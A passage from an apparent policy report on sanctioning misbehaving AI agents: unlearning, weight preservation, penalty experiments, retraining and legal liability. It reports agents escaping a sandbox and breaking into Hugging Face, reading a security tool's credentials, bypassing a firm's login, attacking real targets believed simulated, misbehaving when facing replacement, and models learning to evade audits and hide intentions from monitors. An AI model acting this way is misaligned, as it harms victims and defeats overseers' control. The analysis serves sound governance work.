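Zhang and colleagues (2025) recovered unlearned knowledge without further training. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, they compressed unlearned models by storing each weight in half a byte, a common way to make a model cheaper to run. With unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they should have forgotten before compression and 83% after it, probably because unlearning had changed the weights so slightly that rounding them reversed much of the change. A company that compressed an unlearned model to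 save money could therefore restore the knowledge by accident.

Keeping harmful material out of the training data seems to work better than trying to remove the knowledge later. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models whose developers removed texts on biological threats before training. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, far more than models treated after training. But this approach requires training a new model, so it can't quickly fix one that has already misbehaved.

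All four studies tested whether knowledge came back, so they are weaker evidence about whether a habit would. Their attacks also require access to the weights. Ordinary customers of a hosted model usually cannot retrain or compress it freely, so unlearning may be good enough against them. It offers much less protection if the weights are public or stolen.

Removing a model's ability to hack would also make it less useful for defence, because defenders need much of the same knowledge. A model that could no longer recognise a security flaw could not help fix one. In the consultancy example, the agent's decision to get past a login is a bigger problem than its knowledge of how to do so.

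### Keeping the evidence

Investigators may need the model that a regulator wants to destroy. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, over a dozen state attorneys general have told OpenAI they want it to keep its records of the Hugging Face break-in. The most obvious records are transcripts and network logs, which OpenAI could keep even if it deleted the weights. It is less clear whether the weights count as records.

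The logs record what the agents did, but investigators need the weights to test explanations of why. They can run the model again with one thing changed, such as the wording of the task, and see whether it still breaks in. The UK AI Security Institute relied partly on such replications to find that Mythos 5 had no valid grounds for thinking its targets were simulated. Nobody could have run them if Anthropic had deleted the model straight after the incident. A company facing a lawsuit might also want the weights, to show that the behaviour was rare or that a user's instructions had provoked it.

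Investigators may also need earlier checkpoints. If the developer claims that the habit appeared without warning in the final week of training, investigators could test that claim directly by running checkpoints from previous weeks on the same task. Deleting every checkpoint would remove the danger but also make this test impossible.

The Everalbum order handled this conflict sensibly. It let the company postpone deleting anything that a government agency requested or that the company needed to preserve as evidence in a lawsuit. The company had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why, then delete the material within 30 days after the obligation to keep it ended.

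OpenAI treated some other evidence similarly. When its staff took the compromised package store offline on 5 July, they preserved its storage before building a replacement. After 19 July they also saved the files that agents had left in an outside account, as part of removing them from public view. Those files contained the Hugging Face credentials that helped connect the two investigations, so wiping the account immediately could have destroyed an important clue.

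### Locked storage

The same approach can work for the weights. A developer can keep one encrypted copy offline, delete the others and require several people to approve any use of it. This costs little, since a one-terabyte model fits on an ordinary hard drive.

In July OpenAI chose to store its research model, as described earlier. It has set conditions for bringing models back into use, including a restricted environment, network limits and monitoring, and it decides on each type of work separately. Storage keeps the model available for study, but OpenAI holds the weights and decides when to use them. If outsiders have reason to distrust a developer, a court or regulator could hold one of the keys needed to run the model, so that nobody could run it without that body's agreement.

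In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It was concerned about users who value a particular model, research on older models and the possibility that deletion could wrong the model itself. Some Claude models had also misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, and Anthropic hoped that preservation would make retirement less threatening to them. The policy covers retired models in general, so it does not settle what Anthropic would do with a model that had caused serious harm. A deletion order would presumably override it.

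Deletion avoids the risk that somebody could steal a stored model or that new management could decide to use it. The larger the possible harm, the stronger the case for destroying the model once the investigation is over. For most models the risk of storage looks manageable, particularly if the developer already protects the weights of more capable ones.

### Deleting the consultancy's agent

In the consultancy example, the software company can revoke the agent's access within minutes, but other customers' agents would still run on the same model. Deleting the model's weights would stop those agents too, but only the developer could delete them, because the consultancy and the software company rent access to the model.

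| Measure | Stops other customers' agents from doing the same | Lets investigators rerun the original model | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking the agent's access | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unlearning | Perhaps | Only if the developer keeps the original | Yes, perhaps even by accident |
| Locked storage | Yes, if no other copy is in use | Yes | Yes |
| Deletion | Yes, if no copy survives | No | No |

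The benefit of deleting a model depends on how often it would repeat the offence elsewhere. If it regularly breaks into servers, the developer should withdraw it from all users, but it could do that by putting the model in locked storage. Deletion would also prevent anyone from stealing the model later, and the developer from changing its mind and releasing it again. If the break-in was a one-in-a-million event, destroying a model that thousands of firms use would be very expensive and would protect only one server.

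Neither measure would retrieve the stolen figures, which are now in the consultancy's report and probably in the agent's transcript. An order like Everalbum's would suit those figures better than it would suit the model that took them. If the developer later trained a new model on that transcript, a regulator would have a more familiar reason to order the new model's deletion, because it would derive partly from stolen data, even if it had never broken into anything.

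## Experiments on whether penalties change what AI agents do

Suspension, throttling and deletion remove some or all of an agent's ability to offend. A deterrent is meant to discourage an agent that can still offend, by making the offence not worth committing. Researchers have tested deterrents mostly in simulated towns, markets and shared-resource games, where the crimes are moves in a game and the fines are points or pretend money. The results conflict, probably in large part because the researchers gave the agents different aims.

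### The deterrence condition

The economic theory of deterrence assumes an offender who weighs costs against gains. Such an offender refrains when

p × S > G

where p is the chance of getting caught and penalised, S is the size of the penalty and G is the gain from the offence. Suppose the gain is 10, the chance is 0.2 and the penalty is 40. The expected penalty is 0.2 × 40 = 8, so the offence still pays. Raising the penalty to 60 or the chance to 0.3 would bring the expected penalty to 12, and the offence would no longer be worthwhile.

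The formula treats those two changes as equally good, but research on people finds that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) note this finding in *Guardrails Between Agents*, then test whether it holds for AI agents.

A threatened penalty can influence an AI agent only if the agent has information about it, retains that information and has aims that the penalty would harm. An agent may not meet these conditions. Suppose a court fined the software company over the consultancy agent's break-in. The following Monday's instance would start with the same instructions and have no information about the fine unless somebody had added it. Even if somebody had, the agent's task is to finish a report, and it may give no weight to the company's money. Kolt warns more generally that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on agents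 that act very fast and make decisions people cannot interpret.

### Ten agents in a simulated town

Hyland-Wood and colleagues built a simulated town called CoordX World. They based it on Emergence World, an earlier simulation in which agents worked, voted and made laws, but nothing enforced the rules. When xAI's Grok model ran the agents there, all ten died within four days. The researchers chose Grok for their own town because they wanted a hard case.

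All ten agents ran on the same version of Grok 4.20, but each had its own profile. Every simulated hour, each agent took a turn using some of 39 tools. Four of the tools were for committing crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing credits and setting fire to buildings. Agents earned credits by working and spent them on energy, which they needed to survive.

The researchers conducted four studies totalling 79 runs. They had a stake in the outcome, since two of the three designed CoordX, the record-keeping protocol under test, and all three designed its system of rules. To limit this bias, they registered their hypotheses before each study's main runs and published every run. Each condition had only three to five runs, and the researchers did not test for statistical significance.

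The first study tested prevention. With no enforcement, there were on average 12.3 crimes in a run of three simulated days. Signing every action into a shared record made no clear difference when nothing used the record. When the software blocked every crime before it took effect, the agents made 87 attempts and none succeeded. In other runs the software allowed a limited number of each type of crime, and in one of these the agents used up their allowance of intimidation and turned to punching.

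The second study compared prevention with penalties. The researchers made crime profitable, so a punch or an intimidation earned the offender 80 points of Influence, which raised its wages. Victims and witnesses could report crimes at the police station. Under one system, the chance of proving a report matched the rate at which police take legal action in New South Wales, from 6.5% for arson to 48.6% for intimidation. Under the other, the shared record proved every report of a real crime. Each agent's prompt described the system in force.

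Over five runs of each condition, there were 191 crimes with no enforcement, 267 with ordinary proof and 260 with the shared record. Penalties seemed to increase crime, but few victims walked to the police station, so only 17 of the 267 crimes and 11 of the 260 led to a proven report.

One agent, Anchor, whose profile told it to "manufacture productive conflict", committed about 90% of the crimes in this study. The other nine agents committed 39 crimes with no enforcement, 18 with ordinary proof and 9 with the shared record. The numbers are small and varied a lot between runs, but they suggest that penalties, or their announcement, restrained agents that had no particular reason to offend.

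In the third study, agents could report a crime from anywhere, and they reported about a third of crimes. With the shared record, 36 of 39 reports were proved, compared with 21 of 50 under ordinary proof. Total crimes were also lower with the shared record, at 118 compared with 154. The researchers attribute the reduction to the nine agents other than Anchor, whose crimes fell from 28 to 11. By subtraction, Anchor's crimes also fell, from 126 to 107, but this is a much smaller proportional drop and could easily be chance.

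Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending. The sanctioned agent committed another crime after 49 of the sanctions, and seven of the other eight sanctions came just before the run ended. The median gap before reoffending was one game hour, which is one turn. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

The penalties were too weak by the standard formula, so this does not prove that Anchor was impossible to deter. Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate that an offender gained 80 from intimidation and lost 210 if a report of it was proven. With a third of crimes reported, the expected loss was about 69 when proof was certain and 34 when it was not. Both figures are below 80, so an offender who weighed gains and losses perfectly would also have carried on. Even with certain proof, agents would have had to report more than 38% of intimidations for the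 expected loss to exceed the gain.

Anchor's written reasoning is better evidence that it was indifferent, because there it treated a report as more conflict and not as a drawback. Its profile included an instruction to create conflict, so a larger penalty might not have deterred it.

It is also unclear what restrained the other agents. Those under the shared record read that "a reported crime is always proven", while those without it read only that a reported crime might be proven. Reading that statement could have affected the agents' behaviour even if the record had not supplied any proof.

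The fourth study divided the agents among three organisations and combined prevention with penalties. When one organisation ran the platform honestly, there were no crimes. When it cheated, its own agents committed 71 crimes, and it upheld none of the 42 complaints about them. It also upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents, and each led to a sanction. With a shared record that every organisation checked for itself, the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions. The researchers had expected victims of the dishonest platform to stop complaining or strike back. The victims did neither, and their complaints rose from three on the first day to 24 on the second.

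### Agents that fix prices or divide a market

Sanctions worked much better on agents that ran simulated companies. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents decide how much of each of two products to make. Left alone, such agents often divide the market, with each company largely taking over one product, even though nobody has told them to collude.

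The researchers compared no regulation, a written ban in each agent's prompt, and a system of published penalties. Under the penalty system, a program checked the public market data for signs of collusion. It first issued a warning, then took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum fine of $200, and could then suspend a company for several rounds. Every round, both agents received a notice of their status, the penalties and how to return to good standing.

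Each condition had 90 runs, using models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs with no regulation, 44% with the ban and 5.6% with the penalties. The ban had no reliable effect, and two GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more on average under it. The penalties reduced average collusion in all six combinations of models.

The system issued 427 fines, nearly five per run, so much of the improvement probably came after agents had lost money, not just from reading the rules. The program also looked for collusion using the same measures as the researchers. Agents could therefore have learned to keep those measures low while still colluding in some other way, and the researchers accept that fixed thresholds are vulnerable to this.

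Garra (2026), *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested a penalty that the agents did not know about. Pairs of agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices over 300 rounds. When prices stayed too high, a hidden regulator deducted damages from the agents' profits, and the agents saw only the reduced profits. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, agents whose instructions stressed profitability averaged 0.57 with no regulator. A warning that the market was monitored reduced the average to 0.24, and the hidden damages reduced it to 0.08.

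Garra searched the agents' plans and found no clear sign that they had noticed the regulator. They only had to notice that high prices were earning them less, so they were learning from results rather than responding to a threat. Each condition had only seven runs. Competition from an added third seller with random prices lowered prices further than the damages did.

Prohibitions can work without penalties. In most of the set-ups tested in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), prices were much lower when agents were given a plain instruction not to collude. The paper notes that companies may have little incentive to add such an instruction, and that a regulator may be unable to check whether they have.

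### Games with a shared pot

Economists often study punishment with a game in which each player receives tokens and decides how many to put in a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the players. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping tokens and still taking a share of the pot. Human players usually contribute more when they can pay to fine one another.

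In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran this game with six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model. In the human experiments used for comparison, punishment raised final contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20. Among the AI agents, it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens. At several sizes, the agents tended to punish those that had contributed more, which would be unlikely to encourage contributions. The largest model punished low contributors instead, but its contributions did not rise either. Teo also found that the models did not adjust their play during a game as people do, which would limit the effect of a penalty.

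Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let agents choose each round between a group with sanctions and one without. Agents running on Llama 3.3 almost always joined the group with sanctions and contributed 18.7 tokens out of 20 on average. Agents running on o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, joined it only 28% of the time and contributed 5.4. The Llama agents relied on rewards, giving about 17 for every punishment, so their cooperation is poor evidence that punishment deters. The o1-mini result suggests that an agent able to choose where it operates may choose a place with no penalties.

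Two other experiments suggest that penalties can change agents' behaviour. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), uncooperative agents took over when the researchers let the model decide the size of the punishment, but higher punishment costs moved all the agents to cooperative strategies. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also cite *Law in Silico*, in which harsher perceived punishment lowered simulated crime rates when agents made one-off decisions.

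Agents may also be reluctant to impose harsh penalties on one another. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents shared a fishery and could write and vote on their own laws. They readily drafted laws that would remove a member from the group, but almost never passed them.

### Why the results differ

The simplest explanation is that a penalty works when it reduces what an agent is pursuing. The market agents had instructions to maximise profit, and the regulators took away profit. Anchor had instructions to cause conflict, and its penalties did not make that harder.

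| Agents | Aim in their instructions | How they learned of the penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor, in Hyland-Wood and colleagues | Create conflict | The rules in its prompt, and its own sanctions | Carried on offending |
| The other nine agents in the same town | Various | Mostly the rules in their prompts | Fewer crimes, though the numbers are small |
| Market agents in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Maximise profit | A notice every round, and fines | Severe collusion fell from 50% to 5.6% of runs |
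| Pricing agents in Garra | Maximise long-run profit | Lower profits only | Prices fell almost to the competitive level |

The experiments also differ in how often a penalty followed an offence. Hidden damages applied whenever prices stayed high, and the market regulator acted in 81 of its 90 runs. In the town's third study, about one crime in five led to a sanction. No experiment varied the agents' aims and the chance of detection separately, so it is hard to say how much each affected the results.

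An agent sent to finish a report by Friday is somewhere between Anchor and the market agents. Breaking the law is not its goal, but the report would still be finished if its owner were fined. A penalty tied to the task itself, such as a rule that the consultancy will reject any report containing improperly obtained figures, might influence the agent more, but only if it predicted that somebody would check.

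### Retraining

None of these experiments changed the models' weights. A penalty described in an agent's instructions can affect only the instances that read it, and its effect may end when somebody edits the instructions. Retraining is the closest thing to reform available for an AI system, because it changes the weights and so affects every instance that runs on the new weights.

To retrain the model behind the consultancy's agent, the developer would build many practice tasks like the one that went wrong, such as filling in a report's table when some of the figures are behind another firm's login. The model would attempt each task several times. A scoring program, often another model, would give high marks for leaving the table incomplete and saying so, and low marks for getting past the login. The training software would then adjust the model's weights slightly to make the high-scoring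 behaviour more likely. After many rounds, the developer would test the model on new tasks and, if it behaved well, deploy the retrained model.

The low mark is a kind of penalty, but the training software applies it by changing the model's weights directly, not by threatening the model. It therefore works even if the model does not know about it, remember it or mind it.

How often the scoring program checks for misconduct seems to matter. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models with an imperfect scorer they could learn to exploit. Random audits replaced some answers' marks with those of a better scorer and deducted a fine if the first mark had been far too generous. The researchers set smaller fines when audits were more frequent to keep the expected fine the same, just as a 2% chance of a fine of 100 has the same expected value as a 20% chance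 of a fine of 10.

Frequent mild audits improved the models' answers, while rare severe ones were barely better than none, although the formula predicts equal deterrence in the two cases. This resembles the finding that certainty matters more than severity for people, but the frequently audited models may have improved simply because they also learned from more accurate marks. Each training step used 512 answers, so auditing 2% of them corrected about ten marks, while auditing 20% corrected about 102.

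### Whether retraining carries over to new situations

Reform would do little good if the model learned only to avoid the particular logins in its practice tasks. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite two encouraging results. Extra training on documents about a model's intended behaviour cut one measure of misconduct by an open model from 54% to 7%. When Anthropic replayed the hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real people and organisations, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while newer Claude models did so between 0% and 13% of the time.

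The second result compares different models, so it does not show that retraining improved the behaviour of the model that had offended. The newer models may also have behaved better partly because they were more likely to identify the situation as a possible test.

Training can also carry over to other behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Wang and colleagues trained models using scorers that did not check facts. One scorer gave higher marks for confident detail, and models trained with it invented details about 97% to 100% of the non-existent laws, novels and companies they were asked about. Another gave higher marks for a show of diligence, and models trained with it avoided answering 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions, usually by explaining how to look up the answer. A scorer that punished every use of a login could similarly produce an agent that refused to log in even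 to its own customer's accounts.

Training an agent with penalties could also teach it to hide its offences. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against a monitor of written reasoning taught models to conceal their intentions. In one variant of their own experiment, an audit happened whenever two scorers disagreed by more than a fixed amount. The disagreement then fell just below that threshold for slightly more answers than expected, which they call a first sign that models learn to evade a predictable audit. A developer therefore needs at least one monitor that isn't used in training, to check whether a model that is no longer caught has actually stopped offending.

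Some bad behaviour might survive without showing up in tests. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite experiments in which deceptive behaviour persisted through safety training and stayed dormant until a trigger appeared. Similarly, in the unlearning studies described earlier, a little further training brought back knowledge that models had seemed to lose.

### What the simulations leave out

None of the experiments with sanctions let agents disable the system that detected their offences. In CoordX World, for example, agents could not attack the system that recorded and punished their crimes. An agent that can disable the detector can lower its chance of a penalty and still commit the offence. In July, OpenAI's agents read the credentials of the security tool that had raised the alert about them.

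Simulated penalties are also imposed during the same run, on an agent that keeps the same name. By contrast, nobody traced the Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI for nine days, and many of the instances had stopped running by then. A penalty could have affected only later instances, through new instructions or retraining.

A game also makes it unclear how the model interprets a crime. Hyland-Wood and colleagues do not count Anchor's crimes as a failure of the model, because they were moves in a game. Mythos 5, by contrast, often reasoned that real targets were simulated. Even a severe and well-publicised penalty may not deter an agent that thinks its actions are simulated.

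Good behaviour in a simulation may have causes other than its penalties. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) describes a shared knowledge base with escalating sanctions for agents that misbehave, but no agent triggered a sanction in any run. The reputation system had reduced the influence of misbehaving agents before they reached that point. The existence of sanctions might have deterred some agents, but the simulation could not test this.

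A more direct test would use hacking exercises with no legitimate solution, like the ones OpenAI's agents were stuck on. Researchers could tell agents in some runs that leaving the sandbox carries a penalty, vary the size of the penalty and the chance of detection, and count how many agents try to leave. They would also need runs that mention monitoring but no penalty, since an agent might behave well only because the warning made it suspect a test.

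## Who can be charged, sued or fined

Companies try to avoid penalties, though it is uncertain whether penalties change how AI agents behave. A break-in by an agent could lead to three kinds of proceeding. A prosecutor can charge a person or company with a crime, but must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A victim can sue for compensation, and need only show that the claim is more likely true than not. A regulator or state attorney general can seek fines or a court order, often under rules that require no guilty mind. The public cases over the 2026 break-ins have so far been civil or regulatory, partly because Congress wrote the main American hacking law with human hackers in mind.

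### Hacking charges against the developer

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Ballard Spahr, identifies which offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) might apply when an AI system breaks into a computer on its own.

| Part of section 1030 | What the defendant must have done | Further state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained information | None |
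| (a)(4) | Knowingly accessed a computer without authorisation to further a fraud | Intent to defraud |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sent a program, code or command that caused damage | Intent to cause damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and caused damage | Recklessness about the damage |

"Intentionally" roughly means on purpose, and "knowingly" means being aware of what you are doing. Someone who gets into a stranger's account by mistyping an address has not accessed it intentionally.

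Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that nothing suggests the companies directed their agents to enter other networks. Even if an agent acted on purpose, Raj expects prosecutors to find it hard to attribute that purpose to the company. To convict a company, American courts usually require that an employee committed the crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not employees, and there is no public evidence that any employee wanted the attack.

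Cohen and colleagues counter that, under (a)(5)(B), a company might be reckless if it told a very capable model to exploit security flaws, switched off its safeguards and left it a restricted route to the internet. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly.

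This argument is flawed because (a)(5)(B) requires intentional access, even though recklessness is enough for the damage. A developer that carelessly lets an agent escape has been reckless about the access itself, which the provision does not cover.

The briefing cites two precedents that only partly address this gap. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a programmer whose self-copying program had spread across university, government and military computers without further direction. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court found that a car owner had adequately alleged intent by a manufacturer whose remote software update caused unintended damage. Morris and Porsche deliberately sent code to other people's machines, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to stay in a sandbox.

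A prosecutor could try to prove *wilful blindness* instead. Courts may treat people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it. The best evidence is that an OpenAI team saw unauthorised internet access around 26 May, and that staff let a test continue on 27 June after tracing suspicious scanning to it, though the scanning was on OpenAI's own network. The prosecutor would have to show that someone believed the agents were probably entering strangers' computers and chose not to find out. An employee who thought the test was going to plan was not wilfully blind, however careless the decision to continue it was.

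Federal officials have shown little interest in bringing such a case. Kash Patel, the FBI director, told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". That standard is narrower than the statute, which applies regardless of why anyone created a model, and it would exclude every developer that has disclosed a break-in. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, said only that the department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law. The FBI had announced no investigation by the time Tucker reported these remarks.

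In June, before the Hugging Face break-in, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. It most clearly applies to someone who deliberately uses an agent to break in. Cohen and colleagues think it also increases the risk for companies that test agents with reduced safeguards, but an order about priorities cannot change what prosecutors have to prove.

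### Negligence

A claimant in a negligence case must show that the defendant had a duty to take care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused harm of a kind the law compensates. The claimant does not need to prove that anybody intended a break-in.

Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that under current law courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. Strict liability would make companies pay for harm even if they had been careful. Without it, victims would have to show that a company was at fault in its testing, monitoring, safeguards or decision to release a model. This is difficult while the industry is still working out what reasonable practice is.

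Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared a developer to someone who owns a tiger and doesn't lock its cage. Under the traditional American rule, a tiger's owner generally has to pay for the injuries it causes even if the cage was locked. A court that treated developers the same way would be imposing the strict liability that Calo considers unlikely.

A claimant may not need to explain what went on inside the model. Anat Lior, another law professor, gave Axios the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court could infer fault from the event itself. Fault is harder to infer from a break-in, because a well-run test might occasionally lead to one too. But if the sandbox had an open internet connection, as in Anthropic's April incidents, a court could judge that mistake without understanding the model.

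Courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Under a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, a defendant is careless if it skips a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs among 141,006, so P was about 0.000043 per run. If each bad run cost its victims $1 million, the expected loss would be about $43 per run, and even paying a person to spend five minutes on each transcript would probably be worthwhile. If each cost only $10,000, the expected loss would be 43 cents, and the company could justify only cheap precautions such as automated checks. The two losses are invented, but checking that the internet connection was really closed would be worth the money in either case.

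### Foreseeability after the first incidents

Nobody could have calculated P this way before the first break-ins. A court generally judges a company by what it should have foreseen at the time, so the early incidents give developers their best chance of arguing that they could not have known. According to Tucker, OpenAI has called its models' behaviour "unexpected" and "unprecedented".

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit in November, calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". It argues that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered attacks for nearly a decade and knew its models could be destructive and deceptive. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI's first security hire, Ariel Herbert-Voss, had worked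 there on what would happen when models became good enough to cheat their way through the infrastructure around them.

A general warning is fairly weak evidence, since companies warn about many things that never happen. OpenAI's decision to restart testing on 7 July is stronger evidence, because it had found an unauthorised administrator account two days earlier. By then the company had specific reason to think its agents could get through the sandbox, although it believed it had fixed the problem.

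After OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, no large developer could plausibly claim that it couldn't have foreseen such a break-in. A sandbox mistake that might have been excusable in January could therefore be negligent by August. A smaller company that only rents an agent might be able to plead ignorance for longer, but probably not by much.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision to reduce a safeguard, including the risk assessment and who approved it. A company could use a good record to defend itself against a charge of recklessness, but the other side could also use it if it shows that staff identified a serious risk and went ahead anyway.

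Even a victim who proves carelessness may recover little, because negligence law in many US states restricts claims for purely financial losses where nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. The main cost of a break-in is often staff time, which might count as a purely financial loss.

The CFAA also lets victims sue, and its definition of loss includes the cost of responding to an intrusion. But victims have to prove a violation, including intent, and the statute rules out claims for negligent software design. A company that built a badly behaved model through carelessness alone could therefore escape a CFAA claim.

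### Product liability and responsibility for an agent's acts

Product liability would in some cases avoid the argument about whether a seller took enough care, because it can make the seller liable for a defective product even if the seller took precautions. But American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI had never sold.

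Product law fits the consultancy's agent better, because the software company supplies it commercially. A buyer who orders a market report does not expect the agent to get past another firm's login, so one could reasonably argue that the agent was defective. The firm whose server it entered would still have to show that product law covers the kind of loss it suffered.

An EU product liability directive explicitly covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Axios expects it to make compensation for defective AI software easier to get. But only individuals can claim under it, so a company like Hugging Face could not.

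An employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Extending that rule to AI agents would make developers or deployers pay for an agent's acts without proof that they were careless. But the rule applies only if the employee committed a wrong, so a court would first have to decide whether software can commit one.

In a simpler case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information from its website's chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. The information appeared on the airline's own website and the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, so the tribunal did not need to treat the chatbot as an employee. The decision is a less useful precedent for an agent that moves onto someone else's server.

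Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A claimant must still prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else caused it.

### Testing partners, deployers, users and hosts

Developers are the obvious defendants in the 2026 break-ins because their own tests went wrong. In ordinary use, more parties are likely to share responsibility.

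A hacking charge against Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, would almost certainly fail, because hacking requires intent and the open internet connection came from a misunderstanding between the two companies. In a negligence case, the victims would have to show that Irregular owed them a duty of care and that its checks were inadequate. They could make the same claim against Anthropic and leave the court to divide the blame. Each company could point out that the other should have tested the connection.

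In the consultancy example, a claimant might argue that the software company, as deployer, gave the agent tools that the job did not need, did not require approval for logins or ignored earlier complaints. A prosecutor would need much more, such as messages showing that managers knew the agent broke into servers and kept selling it because its reports were better than competitors'.

A user is liable for a crime mainly if the user wanted the agent to commit it or knew that it would. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else from the class. Asking for a sold-out place invites rule-breaking more than asking for a market report does, but people also ask in the hope of a cancellation. The case against the user would be stronger if the agent had explained its plan and the user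 had approved it.

The user's later actions can also matter. If the consultancy's partner learned where the missing figures came from and sent the report anyway, the other firm might have a separate claim over the use of its trade secrets, regardless of what the partner knew when setting the task.

A host rents out the computers or stores the files that an agent uses. To make a host such as Modal pay for the July attack, a victim would generally have to show that the host knew, or should have known, about the misuse and failed to act. Lior told Axios that hosts may deserve a share of liability when their own choices contribute to the harm, though developers are often best placed to bear most of the liability.

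Liability is harder to assign when a model's weights are public. A business might build an agent on a free model and run it on rented servers, so that no single company both designed the model and controlled its use. The business would usually be the easiest defendant to reach, because it chose the model and the tools.

### Inquiries in Washington and the states

Congress moved faster than the prosecutors. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September, citing "new, disturbing evidence" (Reuters, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He asked 16 questions and requested answers and documents by 1 October (The News International, *OpenAI faces senate probe after Rogue AI agents breach Hugging Face*, 2026). He also called the leadership's decisions "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face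 breach*, 2026). His use of the word has no legal effect, but documents that OpenAI gives Congress could become evidence in court.

Fifteen state attorneys general had already demanded in early August that OpenAI keep its records, including the notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General) says OpenAI "released" an experimental model. This is misleading, because the agents escaped from an internal test. The difference could matter in court, since product laws often apply only once a company has released something.

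Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legally enforceable demand for evidence. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*, reports that Marshall is examining whether the company's safety controls and oversight broke state consumer protection law. Consumer protection law is a natural choice for a state because the state can compare what a company promised about safety with what it did, without having to prove hacking.

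In June, before the Hugging Face break-in, the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI under the state's consumer protection law and common law, the rules developed through court decisions. On 28 September the state asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The same article reports that the Federal Trade Commission has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers.

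The number of possible claimants has also grown. *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that by early October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity linked to its models. Each of these organisations can now investigate and consider suing, although an alert does not mean that agents got into its systems.

### What Hugging Face asked for

Hugging Face is the obvious plaintiff, but it had not sued by the end of September. In July its chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly asked OpenAI to release the agents' records for researchers to study, and to commit $100 million of computing power to help build defences. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported that OpenAI had committed to neither and that nothing compelled it to.

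Delangue calls the break-in the first cyberattack by autonomous agents, while some security researchers blame a badly configured test. The Next Web suggests that if human error was the cause, OpenAI owes an apology rather than a fund. But human error would support a negligence claim for damages, because the claimant has to prove such an error.

### The lawsuit of 29 September

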